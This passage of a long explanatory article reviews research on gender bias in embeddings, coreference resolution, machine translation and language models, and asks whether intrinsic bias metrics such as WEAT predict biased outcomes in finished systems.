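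score = evidence from the rest of the sentence + cos(pronoun, occupation)

In the invented embedding from the first section, "nurse" has a cosine of 0.96 with "she" and 0.28 with "he", and "engineer" has 0.60 with "she" and 0.80 with "he". Suppose the rest of the sentence favours the engineer by 0.30. With "he", the engineer leads by 0.30 + 0.80 − 0.28 = 0.82. With "she", the lead is 0.30 + 0.60 − 0.96 = −0.06, so the system picks the nurse as the person who felt ill. If the rest of the sentence had favoured the engineer by 0.40, the system would have got both sentences right.

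### WinoBias

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), the team that measured the cooking pictures, built a test from such pairs in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. The test, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the gender that dominates the occupation it refers to, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. They used American labour statistics to determine which gender dominates each occupation, from carpenters (2% women) to secretaries (95%). The cutoff is 50%, and 52% of editors are women, so "he" for an editor counts as anti-stereotypical.

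Some of the sentences, like the pair above, require knowledge of the world to resolve the pronoun, while in others grammar is enough. For example, if an engineer phones a nurse and then thanks "her", the pronoun cannot refer to the engineer, because English would need "herself".

The neural system tested used GloVe vectors. On sentences that require world knowledge, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100) was 76.0 when the correct answer fitted the stereotype and 49.4 when it didn't. On sentences that could be resolved by grammar alone, the gap was still 13.5 points.

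The researchers suspected both the embedding and the task data. The system had learned from OntoNotes, a standard collection of texts with the coreferences marked, where over 80% of the people referred to by "he" or "she" were male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely to include a job title. To balance the data, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of the texts. They first replaced names with codes so that the swap wouldn't produce sentences like "John went to her house". Separately, they replaced the GloVe vectors with vectors corrected by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method.

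| Version of the neural system | Gap, world knowledge needed | Gap, grammar enough | Score on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| Names replaced with codes | 21.3 | 16.1 | 66.4 |
| Codes and corrected embedding | 7.9 | 0.9 | 66.5 |
| Codes and gender-swapped data | 5.9 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| All three changes | 1.1 | 2.1 | 66.3 |

Compared with the version that only replaced names with codes, the corrected embedding alone reduced the first gap by 13.4 points, and the swapped data alone reduced it by 15.4. These reductions add up to 28.8 points, more than the full gap of 21.3, so the gap can't be split into one part due to the embedding and another due to the task data. Most of it seems to require both vectors that place "secretary" near "she" and training texts in which using that association improves the system's score.

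A similar correction made the occupation classifier of Prost and colleagues more biased. The results probably differ because that classifier could use the pronoun directly, whereas WinoBias tests the link between the pronoun and the job title, which the correction weakens.

Together, the three changes lowered the score on pro-stereotypical sentences from 76.0 to 63.9 and raised it on anti-stereotypical ones from 49.4 to 62.8, so the average hardly changed. The original system had been getting some answers right only because they matched the stereotype.

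Two results are reasons not to put too much weight on the embedding. An older rule-based system had the largest gap, 39.2 points, and such systems used lists of how often a phrase occurs in male and female contexts instead of word vectors. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes texts, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Ordinary texts usually contain enough other clues to resolve the pronoun, so WinoBias measures how a system handles hard cases, not how often it errs on everyday text.

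### ELMo and BERT

Gender bias can persist in contextual embeddings, even though they can give "engineer" a different vector in a sentence about a woman. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) found two gender directions in the vectors of ELMo, a contextual model from 2018. One represents the gender of the context, and the other represents the gender associated with the occupation. In a sentence about a woman, "lawyer" therefore picks up a female signal from the context but keeps the male signal associated with the occupation.

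The gender signal from the context was also less reliable for women. A classifier given only the occupation word's vector predicted the person's gender correctly for 95.1% of the men and 80.6% of the women. In ELMo's training text, male pronouns were about three times as common as female ones, and more than twice as common even alongside stereotypically female occupations.

With ELMo, the gap on sentences that require world knowledge was 29.6 points, slightly more than the 26.6 with GloVe alone. (The paper's introduction describes the disparity as "nearly 30% higher", but its table shows that nearly 30 points is the gap itself, not the increase.) On sentences where grammar was enough to resolve the pronoun, the gap fell from 13.5 to 7.1. ELMo helped the system use grammar, but the score on anti-stereotypical sentences that require world knowledge stayed at 49.5. The ELMo system also had a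 newer design, so the change in embedding may not explain all of the difference.

Adding gender-swapped training data again closed nearly all of the gap. A less demanding method, which averaged the ELMo vectors of each test sentence with those of its gender-swapped twin, reduced the larger gap only to between 11 and 14 points. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) found that in systems using both static and contextual vectors, correcting only the static ones could reduce the WinoBias gap.

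In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) studied a different error, in which a system built on BERT links a pronoun to nobody. They trained a small network that used BERT's vectors to decide whether a pronoun in a Wikipedia passage referred to one of two names or to neither. The training data contained 1,000 male and 1,000 female pronouns, and "neither" was correct for 103 of the male ones and 98 of the female ones. Yet the network gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones.

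Kurita and colleagues blame BERT, because the training data were balanced. That is plausible, but equal numbers don't guarantee that the passages were equally difficult, and they tried no other embedding for comparison. They also checked whether the error depended on the topic, using a measure that has BERT fill in blanks:

association = log [ P("he" in "___ is a programmer") / P("he" in "___ is a ___") ]

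Dividing by the second probability corrects for BERT's general preference for "he". The network was more likely to link "she" to nobody when a passage's topics leaned more towards men by this measure. The rank correlation was only 0.207, so topic explains little of the error.

Failing to link "she" to the woman it refers to is a representational harm, because the system's account of the text leaves her out. The harm could become allocational if, for example, software compiled professional profiles from news articles and credited her work to a man or to nobody.

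### Current language models

Large language models resolve pronouns as they answer questions, without a separate coreference system. *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias*, a post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, reported strong bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on WinoBias questions, although both had probably seen the test in training. According to figures quoted in *gender bias in large language models* (2023), GPT-4 answered 26% of the anti-stereotypical questions and 8% of the stereotypical ones wrongly, compared with 34% and 12% for GPT-3.5. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) wrote new sentences to avoid familiar test questions and still found biased assumptions in all four models they tested.

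More recent models can resolve pronouns correctly in clean sentences but follow the stereotype when the text contains errors. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) added typical language-learner errors to WinoBias sentences. In one example, a lawyer thanks a nurse for "his meticulous concern". The model correctly chose the nurse as the referent of "his" in all ten attempts. After the researchers inserted a stray "A" before "lawyer" and a stray "within" before "his", it chose the lawyer in all ten. With "her" in the same faulty sentence, it chose the nurse in eight. These are selected examples, so they show that the failure occurs but not how common it is. If it is common, people writing in a second language are the most exposed to it, and the scoring systems for school answers also treated them worse.

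This fits the arithmetic above, in which the association determines the outcome only when the other evidence is weak. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports direct signs of such competition inside open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families. The models had to choose the next pronoun for a technician in a text that had called the technician "they" and then a customer "she". A model could copy the technician's own pronoun, repeat the latest pronoun, or use the stereotypical "he". The researchers transplanted parts of a model's internal activity from one text to another and checked whether its choice of pronoun changed to match. All three mechanisms were active at once, and a weighted mixture of them accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. The stereotype was hard to separate from correct copying,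 because both attach a pronoun to the occupation.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones may use the evidence better. However, the associations persist in newer models. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten newer models to imagine who might have written childlike phrases about things such as dolls and action figures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 chose the stereotypical gender about nine times in ten, for girls and boys alike. These guesses aren't errors, since the phrases usually don't reveal the writer's gender. Other models treated the genders unequally. Qwen3.6 attributed every masculine phrase to a boy but departed from the stereotype for a quarter of the feminine ones, while Mistral Small 4 departed from it more often for masculine phrases.

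A good result on the original WinoBias sentences is therefore only weak evidence that a model is unbiased. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) adds that some of the sentences meant to require world knowledge contain more clues to meaning than others. This makes it unclear whether a modern model is responding to the meaning or to the pronoun.

### Why translation forces a choice

Hungarian uses one pronoun, "ő", for both "he" and "she". A Hungarian sentence can call someone an engineer without giving the person's gender, but the usual English translation needs one pronoun or the other. Spanish and French also require a gender for most job titles. A human translator can ask or read further, but a system given only one sentence typically outputs the most likely version, which exaggerates an imbalance as a cut-off can in a classifier.

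*Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) showed that Google Translate rendered Hungarian's gender-neutral pronoun as "he" for engineers and CEOs, and as "she" for nurses and bakers. Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, found that Google Translate's pronoun choices were closer to Hungarians' perceptions of who works in each occupation than to the real proportions of men and women. The errors went against both genders, but much more often against women.

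Sometimes, unlike in the Hungarian cases, the source gives the gender and the system mistranslates it. If a doctor asks a nurse "to help her in the operation", the doctor is a woman, and a Spanish translation should use the feminine form of "doctor". To get this right, the system first has to resolve "her" to the doctor. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, tested four commercial and two academic systems on such sentences and found gender-biased errors in all eight target languages.

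### Changing only the embeddings

In *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019) tested how much the embedding matters by training the same English–Spanish system on the same 16.6 million sentences and changing only its initial word vectors. Their test sentences used many different occupations in a pattern such as "I've known Mary for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk". Because the friend is Mary, the correct translation of "friend" is "amiga", not the masculine "amigo".

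When the sentence contained "him" or "John", every version produced "amigo" at least 99.9% of the time. With "Mary", the version without pretrained vectors produced "amiga" 69.5% of the time. For the versions with pretrained vectors, the result depended on whether the vectors went into the encoder (which processes the English), the decoder (which generates the Spanish), or both. The table gives the percentage of "amiga" for "Mary".

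| Starting vectors | Encoder only | Decoder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.0 | 4.0 | 90.0 |
| GloVe, corrected by the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| GN-GloVe, trained to confine gender to certain positions | 7.7 | 51.8 | 56.4 |

The experiment shows that starting vectors can change the gender in a translation, even though further training adjusted them. It doesn't show that less biased vectors reliably lead to less biased translations. In the last column, accuracy was 90% with the original GloVe vectors and 100% with the corrected ones, but the same corrected vectors gave 0% when used in the decoder alone, and one of the two methods for reducing bias did worse than no pretrained vectors. Swings this large could also partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

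The percentages also exclude the job title, where the stereotype is most likely to show. Several versions described a female friend as "mecánico de refrigeración", the masculine form of "refrigeration mechanic". Only the version with GN-GloVe in both places used the feminine "mecánica", although it was worse at recognising Mary as a woman than the version without pretrained vectors.

### Recent translation systems

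Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested newer translation systems on Basque, which has no grammatical gender or gendered pronouns. They adapted WinoBias and a similar test into 1,827 Basque sentences, had 15 systems translate them into Spanish and 14 into French, and compared the gender of each translated job title with employment figures for the Basque Country. The systems included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate.

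All of them favoured masculine forms. These were most overrepresented for housekeepers, 96.5% of whom are women, and the pattern was similar for tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers. Only nurses were consistently represented as female more often than the figures would predict, and the difference was slight. *ConGA* (2026) reports a similar masculine default when language models translate from English into Italian.

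Stereotypes alone can't explain this, since a system that followed them would translate "housekeeper" as feminine. Spanish and French use the masculine when the gender is unknown, and Murillo and colleagues think the likely cause is this convention, along with the greater frequency of masculine forms in the training data. One could defend the masculine as correct usage, but a reader of the translation will often picture a man.

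Occupational associations have some influence on top of this default. For Spanish, the correlation between an occupation's share of feminine translations and its share of women was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. Murillo and colleagues count a higher correlation as better alignment with reality, but someone who objects to guessing gender from a job would consider GPT-5 the worse of the two.

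They describe the harm as misrepresentation, a kind of representational harm. Their test counts words and doesn't measure how the translations affect the people who read them or appear in them. *What the Harm?* (2024) studies those effects with human participants. Translation could also cause allocational harm if another system uses the translated text. Suppose a marketplace for freelancers translates a Basque consultant's profile into French before ranking it. The translation system has to choose a grammatical gender, and in the tests by Jouanneau and colleagues, that choice alone often moved a profile into or out of the top ten. With the model in those tests that most favoured men, a woman would rank higher if the translation defaulted to the masculine than if it correctly described her as a woman.

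## Whether bias measured in embeddings predicts biased outcomes

Changing the word vectors can turn a correct "amiga" into an incorrect "amigo", and changing the embedding model can drop a candidate from a shortlist. A developer choosing between two embeddings would therefore like to know beforehand which will lead to more equal treatment. Intrinsic measures such as WEAT are quick to use because they need only the vectors and a few word lists. Extrinsic measures, which are taken from the outputs of a finished system, require building that system and finding test texts labelled with both the right answer and the group concerned. Many researchers used intrinsic measures, assuming that a more biased embedding produces a more biased system.

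When Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues published *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* in 2021, they knew of no research confirming that bias measured in embeddings predicts biased outcomes, although they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences.

The assumption combines two claims that can fail separately, that the embedding affects how the system treats people and that the measure shows by how much. In the averaging classifier described earlier, only the part of the difference between two names' vectors, v_a − v_b, that lies along the weights, w, affects the score. A WEAT-style test measures the same difference along another direction, g. In an invented example, two embeddings, P and Q, have two numbers per word, and v_a − v_b is (3, 0) in P and (0, 3) in Q. If g is (1, 0) and w is (0, 1), the test measures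 a bias of 3 in P and none in Q, but the classifier scores the two names differently only when it uses Q.

### Embeddings made more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues varied the bias in word embeddings to see whether the systems using them changed too. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors on Wikipedia for pronoun resolution and on tweets for hate speech detection, and used two methods to make more and less biased versions. One deletes sentences from the corpus before training. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens a stereotype, while removing sentences like "She was a talented analyst" strengthens it. The other, an algorithm called Attract-Repel, adjusts the vectors after training. It moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to reduce bias, or the reverse to increase it.

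They avoided subtracting a gender direction because they expected it to improve only the WEAT score. Earlier work had shown that most words keep the same neighbours after the subtraction.

For each version of the embeddings, they computed the WEAT effect size, froze the vectors, trained a system on them, and measured the gaps in precision and recall. For pronoun resolution, they compared WinoBias sentences that fit the stereotype with sentences that contradict it. For English hate speech, they labelled ten thousand tweets by hand according to whether the target was male, female or neutral. The Spanish data had labels for hate speech against women and against migrants.

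Spanish also needed new word lists. The existing ones were translated literally from English, and nearly all their science and art nouns were grammatically feminine, including "ciencia", "geometría", "escultura" and "novela". Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so a test with these lists partly measures grammar. The researchers switched to adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica".

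| Task | Relation between the WEAT score and the gap |
|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, English | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| Hate speech against men and women, English | None overall, but for recall positive among embeddings altered after training and negative among those altered through the corpus |
| Hate speech against women, Spanish | Never positive, and negative for precision with fastText |
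| Hate speech against migrants, Spanish | Positive for recall in one setting, negative for precision with word2vec |

No correlation held across all tasks, languages and algorithms. In English hate-speech detection, a lower WEAT score went with a smaller recall gap when the researchers had adjusted the trained vectors, but with a larger gap when they had edited the corpus. This result is the most troubling for anyone who uses WEAT to check a correction, because they can't tell from a lower score alone whether the recall gap is smaller or larger.

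FastText was less predictable than word2vec, probably because it builds a word's vector from fragments of the word. "Childish" shares fragments with "child" and with every other word that contains the same letter sequences, so changing one word's associations also changes those of others. The Spanish results deserve less weight because they rest on fewer versions, and the researchers attributed the one positive correlation for migrants to noise. Their test for migrants also relied on names, which are rare in tweets because people address each other by username.

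### Matching the words

Pronoun resolution, the task closest to what WEAT measures, gave the clearest correlation. Even there the match was loose, since one WEAT test compares mathematics with the arts, whereas WinoBias is about occupations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) asked whether the missing correlation was simply a result of this mismatch.

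They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of each embedding and took the WEAT word lists from the test data. For WinoBias, the lists were its male and female occupations, plus "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used pointwise mutual information to find the words most typical of hateful tweets, of harmless tweets and of each group, then chose among them by hand. They also compared tweets that a dialect model classed as white with tweets it classed as African-American English. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1.

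| Word lists | WinoBias | Hate speech, men and women | Hate speech, white and African-American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the test data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.23 to 0.24 |
| Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For pronouns, matching the words turned no correlation into a very strong one. For hate speech, it made little difference.

However, Katô and Miyao also changed the words they used to alter the embeddings, which is a second possible cause of the improvement. In the top row they moved the WinoBias occupations and similar words closer to one gender or the other, and in the bottom row they moved words related to the standard lists. If someone moves "secretary" away from "she", a WEAT test that contains "secretary" and a WinoBias sentence about a secretary will both reflect the move. The top row is therefore good evidence that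 moving these vectors changes what the system does, but weaker evidence that WEAT would identify the less biased of two unaltered embeddings.

Even when bias scores correlate strongly with outcomes, a score of zero doesn't guarantee unbiased outcomes. Embeddings with a WEAT score of 0 still gave an F1 gap of about 0.1, or 10 points on the scale used earlier for WinoBias. This gap may well come from the training texts, in which men far outnumber women. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a neutral embedding did not produce neutral answers in retrieval for chatbots.

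To explain why hate speech detection differs, Katô and Miyao point out that WinoBias tests whether a system links a particular pronoun to a particular occupation, which is almost the association that WEAT measures. A hate speech detector classifies the whole tweet, and a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful. They also expected the gaps in precision and recall to move in opposite directions. If an embedding places African-American English close to hateful words, the detector will flag more tweets written in it, so precision for those tweets should fall, recall should rise, and F1, which combines the two, should hardly change. The correlations did not clearly show even this pattern, and Katô and Miyao say they cannot explain why.

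### Nineteen contextual models

Bias is harder to measure in contextual models, because a word has no single vector. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their intrinsic measures were a contextual version of WEAT, the fill-in-the-blank measure of Kurita and colleagues, and StereoSet, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. For the extrinsic measures, they fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech and compared false positive rates between groups. They also had the models continue sentences from Wikipedia and scored the results for toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes.

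Across gender, race and religion, the 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive. The five correlations for stereotypes ranged from −0.32 to 0.10, and none was significant.

These figures rule out a dependable relation but not a moderate one. With 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, and for the 12 models that could generate text, the threshold is about 0.58. The models also differ in size, design and training text, any of which might affect the outcome. Cao and colleagues summarised each model by the variance of its scores across groups, which does not show which group fares worst. A model that associates Muslims with unpleasant words and later flags harmless comments about Christians could therefore look consistent.

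### The same gaps from a different starting point

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) also changed one model on purpose. They tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the assumption that associations a model acquires in pretraining survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise occupations in the scrubbed biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues and to flag toxic comments in the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the embedding, reduced its bias to various degrees, or replaced the pretrained model with one with random weights.

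On the biographies, these changes greatly altered the intrinsic scores but barely affected the outcomes. Surgeons were about 1.3 times as likely to be recognised when described as "he" as when described as "she", however strong the correction was. Even a model without any pretraining produced almost the same pattern of gaps across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 86% for the pretrained model, so the similarity isn't due to a failure to learn the task.

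Yet in the unaltered model, intrinsic and extrinsic bias did correlate, at 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for comments. Steed and colleagues explain this by a common cause. Women are more often nurses, so the text used for pretraining associates nurses with women, and the biographies include more female nurses. To separate the two influences, they fitted an equation across all the versions of the model:

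log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (pretrained association) + β₂ × (share of women in the task data) + controls

The TPR ratio is the true positive rate for women divided by that for men. A 10% increase in the share of women corresponded to a 6.5% higher ratio. Reducing the pretrained association by as much as the correction did for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts.

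The pretrained association mattered more for toxic comments than for the biographies. A one-standard-deviation increase in a model's negative sentiment about a group was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, while a 10% increase in the proportion of toxic comments among those mentioning the group was associated with a 6.3% higher rate. These are associations, so they cannot prove that the task data caused the gaps, but they are consistent with the experiment on the biographies.

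Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work at the bank Wells Fargo, with BERT in place of RoBERTa. They also concluded that the task data matter more than the bias of the pretrained model. Balancing the numbers of women and men within each occupation didn't help in either study. But when Baksi and colleagues deleted 75 words whose BERT vectors lay close to "he" or "she", the gap shrank in every occupation. Choosing the words by their position on a word2vec gender direction worked about equally well. An embedding can therefore help find gendered words in the task data, even when its own bias score predicts the outcome poorly.

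Not every result on contextual models fits this pattern. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) found that correcting bias in a model before fine-tuning it for later tasks showed promise. Their correction was also a round of fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour as well as the position of its vectors.

### Pictures and prompts

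Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) chose ten versions of the image-search model CLIP with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias, and used each to build a system that answers questions about pictures and writes captions. They computed 28 correlations between bias in the original model and bias in the finished system, for various measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone. None was significant, and most were weak. The strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. Ten models are too few to detect a moderate relation reliably, but a strong and general one should have appeared in at least one of the 28 correlations.

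In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues compared gender bias in four open language models before and after prompting. Using WinoBias sentences, they computed a selection bias for each of 40 occupations, which is how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male minus how often it does so when the pronoun is female. They first counted whichever of the two occupations the model gave the higher probability as the next words, then put the question as a multiple-choice prompt. The correlations between the two measurements were 0.94 or higher, and occupations with a strong male or female bias before prompting also had one afterwards. In a test with questions about other groups, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

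Ramos and colleagues calculated correlations across models, while Sivakumar and colleagues calculated them across occupations within a single model. A correlation across occupations shows that the model keeps its pattern of stereotypes, but not how strong they still are, because the correlation would be 1 even if every bias were halved. The table gives the average size of the selection bias, regardless of direction.

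| Model | Before prompting | Prompt with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Mistral (7B) | 34.1% | 29.2% |
| Falcon (40B) | 29.5% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 22.0% | 11.2% |

After prompting, the larger Llama's bias fell by half, but its pattern stayed the same. In sentences where grammar determines the answer, the smaller Llama's bias fell from 27.7% to 5.6%. The smaller Llama also went from the most biased of the four models to the second least biased, while the larger Llama was the least biased both times. This change in ranking is the comparison that matters to someone choosing a model, but four models are far too few for a conclusion.

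"Intrinsic" has a different sense here because Sivakumar and colleagues measured the model's choice of words rather than the geometry of its vectors. They state that their correlations do not establish a cause, but their study does refute the idea that bias in a pretrained model can safely be ignored.

### Do the measures capture different things?

The simplest explanation of the conflict is that researchers have often compared scores for unrelated associations. The WinoBias result of Katô and Miyao supports this, as does the contrast between the 2025 studies. Sivakumar's team used the same sentences, occupations and formula for both measurements, whereas Ramos's team compared, for example, how well CLIP finds captions for men and women with how accurately a chatbot answers questions about them. The strong correlations that Ghate and colleagues found for image retrieval also came from using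 the same faces and similar words in both measurements.

Cao and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words in their contextual WEAT with words typical of harmless and toxic comments. For gender, the correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. For race, the correlation with false positives in hate-speech detection rose from −0.05 to 0.49, but the correlation with toxicity in generated text stayed at 0.41. Restricting the stereotype measures to racial groups that both data sets covered raised one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19 and another from −0.18 to 0.08, but neither was significant.

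Mismatched measures therefore explain part of the conflict, but not the weak results for hate speech, where matching the words hardly helped. Also, the more closely an intrinsic measure resembles the final task, the less informative it is about other tasks and the less work it saves.

### Does fine-tuning hide the starting point?

Another explanation is that training on a task erases differences between embeddings. The arithmetic is simple for a linear model that learns in many small steps to minimise squared errors. Suppose two copies start with different weights along some direction and train on the same data. After T steps, the difference between them is

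remaining difference = (1 − η × h)^T × starting difference

Here η is the step size and h reflects how much the training texts vary along that direction. If η × h is 0.01, then 0.7% of the difference remains after 500 steps. If the training texts don't vary along the direction at all, h is 0 and the whole difference remains. Neural networks follow this formula only roughly, but it suggests that an embedding's bias will survive both in systems with little or no training on the task and for words that the task data don't cover.

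Much of the evidence fits the idea that pretrained bias matters less when a system is trained on plenty of informative task data. The biographies provided many examples with a lot of information about gender and work, and the pretrained starting point hardly affected the results. Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, so there is no task training to counter the stereotypes, and they appear in the output. The same is true of zero-shot searches of images and résumés. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work on vision models in which pretrained bias affected the outcome only if the task data were scarce or biased themselves.

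Training also has to be relevant to an association to change it. The instruction tuning that turns a language model into an assistant barely changed the gender associations of Mistral and Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the models' biases before and after tuning, and Falcon's average bias fell only from 30.9% to 29.5%.

Ramos and colleagues propose a specific version of this explanation for CLIP. They froze both CLIP and the language model and trained only a small network to connect them. They argue that the versions of CLIP became alike because each had to fit the same language model. To check, they listed the cosines between all pairs of pictures for each model, then compared the lists for each pair of models. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 to 0.994.

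The convergence may be real, but this measurement can't establish it, because the lists were already very similar before training. If the connecting network gives all pictures somewhat similar vectors, every entry in every list might be near 0.9, and any two such lists have a cosine near 1 even if the models differ in other ways. Subtracting the average from each list first would remove this effect.

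Overwriting also can't explain the results on static embeddings, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues froze the vectors during training. The layers above the vectors could still have learned to ignore an association or to use a different one.

### How reliable are the measures?

An unreliable measure correlates poorly with everything, itself included. If r is the true correlation between two quantities, and each reliability is the correlation that a measure would have with an independent repetition of itself, then

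observed correlation = r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

If the true correlation between embedding bias and biased outcomes were 0.8 and each measure had a reliability of 0.5, a study would find a correlation of 0.4. Several studies show that bias scores depend heavily on arbitrary choices, so we should expect weak correlations.

One such choice is which word lists, also called seeds, to use. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 influential papers, seven of which had taken lists from earlier research on bias. Some lists contained the prejudice they were supposed to detect. One for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work included "mom", which guarantees a link with women. A list of surnames for black Americans and one for white Americans both included Harris and Robinson.

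They then measured how close six lists of female words were to unpleasant words in embeddings trained on book reviews. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romances, but for reviews of history and biography the results varied so much that the choice of list could change which genre appeared to portray women more negatively.

The pairing of words mattered too. With pairs such as "man" and "woman", one direction accounts for much of the variation, and researchers use it as the gender direction. When Antoniak and Mimno paired the same words at random, no single direction stood out. But with words for rich and poor, random pairs gave a stronger main direction than intended pairs such as "richest" and "poorest". A strong direction therefore doesn't prove that a researcher has found the intended concept.

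The choice of test data has similar effects. Ramos and colleagues grouped pictures by theme and compared 29 versions of CLIP on each group. The version with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars. Across versions, overall gender bias had almost no correlation with gender bias on sports pictures (−0.01).

The cosine between two vectors depends on what they share as well as on how they differ, so it can mislead as a measure of bias. In the audit of hiring embeddings described earlier, Yadav counted a lower cosine between women's and men's biographies as a sign of more bias. In an invented example, one model places a woman's biography at (10, 1) and a man's at (10, −1), so their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. Another model places them at (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 3/5, or 0.60. The second model looks far more biased by this measure, although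 the two biographies are exactly 2 apart in both models. The cosines differ only because the coordinate that the biographies share is 10 in the first model and 2 in the second. Subtracting each model's average vector leaves the biographies at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in both.

Yadav's result for knowledge distillation proved unstable in this way, both after re-centring and after removing the directions along which the vectors varied most. Statistical tests had not revealed this instability. All 28 occupations had moved in the same direction, which produced a p-value below one in a hundred million.

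An earlier version of the analysis wrongly treated up to 290 million pairs of biographies as independent observations, although each biography occurs in thousands of pairs, and found a p-value near zero for a difference in cosine of 0.0046. Yadav corrected this by counting each occupation once. A separate test with stereotyped sentences still suggested more bias after distillation for some categories, so the conclusion may still hold even though the raw cosine is in doubt.

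Extrinsic measures can also be unstable. When Cao and colleagues raised the setting that makes GPT-2's word choices more random, the share of sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Unreliability is a serious problem, but it can't be the whole explanation either. WEAT's correlation with WinoBias reached 0.9 once the two tests used matching words, which could not happen if WEAT scores were mostly noise.

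### Effects that the measures miss

The choice of embedding may still affect how a system treats different groups. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained their English hate-speech detector on unmodified word2vec and fastText vectors. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. The labels and the detector's design were the same, so changing the embedding algorithm reversed the gap, unless chance differences between training runs played a large part. Recall was 6 points lower for hate speech against men with both algorithms, and embeddings with quite different WEAT scores had almost the same recall gap.

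Conversely, a bias measure can have some predictive value even when the embedding has little effect on the outcome. In the biographies, the association measured in the pretrained embeddings correlated with the gap in true positive rates, yet removing the pretraining left the gap almost unchanged. The association and the gap were correlated because both reflected who does which job.

The toxicity filter gives the clearest sign that an embedding itself has an influence. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" from the task data and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest. The pattern of false positives across the terms hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 to the original. The filter still flagged the single word "gay" as toxic, an association that can only have come from pretraining because the word no longer appeared in the task data.

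When they repeated the experiment with a model that had no pretraining, the original pattern vanished, and the correlation fell to 0.09. But that model needed only a few comments containing "gay" to show the same bias as the pretrained one. Avoiding the bias therefore required both deleting the comments and giving up pretraining. With the full task data, giving up pretraining lowered accuracy from 94% to 67%.

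## Where in the pipeline correction works

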